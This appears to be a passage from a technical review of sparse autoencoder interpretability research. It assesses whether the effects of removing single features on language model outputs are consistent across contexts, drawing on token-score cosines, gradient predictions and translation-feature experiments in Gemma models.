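The threshold of 0.80 is high. By the earlier calculation for CLIP, it requires a shared component that accounts for 80% of each change's squared length. Among CLIP's changes from two to three, those for fingers were the most consistent, but even they would fail, because their similarity of 0.74 to their own average implies a similarity of only about 0.55 (0.74²) between pairs.

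The undefined features all failed the single-direction test, so they don't weaken the finding that such directions are rare. But some could have an average cosine of 0.7, which would make them fairly predictable. The researchers warn against extending their conclusions about geometry to the undefined cases, which make up two-thirds of the pointer-like selections and more than half of the value-like features they tested.

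The cosine also gives every token equal weight, including the many that have almost no chance of coming next. Suppose removing a feature lowers the score of "France" by 3 in every context and raises or lowers the score of each of 256,000 other tokens by 0.02, at random in each context. The squared length of the constant part is 9, and that of the random part is 256,000 × 0.0004, or about 102. The average cosine is then 9/111, or 0.08, so the feature fails the test even though its effect on "France" is constant. Real changes can't be this random, because the model computes all the scores from 2,304 numbers, but the average cosine can still be low when the effect on the token that matters is stable.

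### Effects on a single word

Effects look steadier when researchers measure only one relevant word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that word's score. Each test covered one layer of a model with one type of SAE. In 178 of 208 tests, removing these features lowered the score significantly more than removing other features of similar strength did. In Llama 3.1 8B, 88.3% of the 2,872 features had an effect in the expected direction.

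These figures average over many positions, so the effect could still reverse in some contexts. Cho and colleagues also chose features whose vectors lie close to the word's own input vector, which by itself makes an effect on that word more likely. In a comparison with other features equally close to a word's vector, the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

The effect of removing a feature on one answer also seems to depend predictably on context. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features and measured the change in the answer's log probability. They predicted each change from the model's gradient on that prompt, which is the formula J(x)v applied to one output. Among removals that had any effect, these predictions had the right sign 91–97% of the time across four combinations of model and SAE. Predictions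 from a linear probe, based on how the answer's probability varies with the feature's activation, had the right sign only 17–35% of the time.

The probe may do worse than guessing partly because it reads only the last position, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only earlier in the prompt. But the gradient's success suggests that much of the variation in a feature's effects comes from differences in J(x) between prompts rather than from noise.

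### One operation, many words

A feature can have the same meaning across contexts even if removing it changes the output differently in each one. Suppose a feature means "copy this". Removing it lowers the score of "apple" when the model is copying "apple", and the score of "car" when it is copying "car". As vectors of token scores, the two changes are nearly perpendicular, but the feature does the same job in both contexts. If researchers instead measured the score of whichever word the model should copy, they would find the same effect both times. The Othello directions likewise looked inconsistent until researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

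A fixed vector can trigger an operation whose output varies. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used prompts that demonstrate a task with examples to extract a vector representing that task. Adding the vector made models perform the task in different settings, including ordinary text with no examples.

This defence of the global view is plausible for pointer-like features, but the removal test doesn't establish it. Removing groups of these features lowers accuracy, which shows that the groups support the right answer, whatever that answer is. Some features in a group might not do so, or might have different roles in different prompts. A direct test would remove one feature at a time and measure the score of the correct answer in each context.

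The same defence doesn't work for value-like features, since a feature for France should affect mostly the same words wherever it appears. The researchers suggest that the effect of removing the feature depends on the prompt's grammar, so removing it might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another.

It is also doubtful that most of the value-like features represent facts about countries. For the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the whole dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with the same layer of the same model. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, so selection by RAVEL is weak evidence that a single feature represents a fact.

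### Translation features in several languages

Starting to translate is the same operation in every language, even though the words differ, so translation can be used to test a constant operation. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 that perform this operation, searching for those that were active in most translation prompts and whose influence pointed in a consistent direction. They measured that influence on the SAE's approximation of the activation, before later layers had acted on it, so a high consistency score does not establish a consistent effect on the output.

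In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. They kept a feature if a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in how removing it changed the model's activations. Between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting, and 22 passed in all four. Neither of the two features that Wu and colleagues highlighted was among the 42 for English to Chinese, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same SAEs.

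They then removed each of the 22 features, or doubled its activation, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Most removals changed the score by less than a point. These four Gemma 2 features had the largest effects when removed:

| Feature | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instructions | Chinese to Japanese, English instructions |
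|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, no. 5717 | −5.85 | −0.49 | −3.96 | −4.79 |
| Layer 24, no. 8119 | −3.07 | +0.84 | −1.89 | −1.44 |
| Layer 25, no. 348 | −8.82 | +2.96 | −8.74 | −12.07 |
| Layer 25, no. 14186 | −9.12 | +1.61 | −5.72 | −7.59 |

Only the layer 10 feature made translations worse in all four settings when removed and better in all four when doubled. The same was true in 19 further settings, which added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Removing it on English-to-Chinese prompts raised the share of responses that were not in Chinese, or not clearly in any language, from 35.6% to 52.9%. Doubling it had little effect on summarising or on finding names in text. The feature therefore seems to start translation regardless of language, which is good evidence for a global effect.

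The failure of the other 21 suggests that how regularly a feature is active is a poor guide to its effect. It is weaker evidence for local meaning, because most of these features had little effect anywhere. Removing the three late features in the table hurt translation into Chinese and Japanese but helped translation into English. They may have one consistent role, such as favouring languages other than English, that helps or harms translation depending on the target language. Only one of the four settings had English as its target, so this explanation needs testing on more language pairs.

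Gemma 3 gave the same main result, with 22 recurring features, one of them strong, but its weaker features behaved more consistently. Seven of the 22, including the strong one, improved translation in all four settings when doubled and worsened it in all four when removed. For the six weaker features in this group, 39 of the 48 changes in score were smaller than a point, and the settings shared the same underlying sentences, so some of this agreement could be noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one feature at a time, and several weak features could have a large effect together, as the groups of pointer-like features did.
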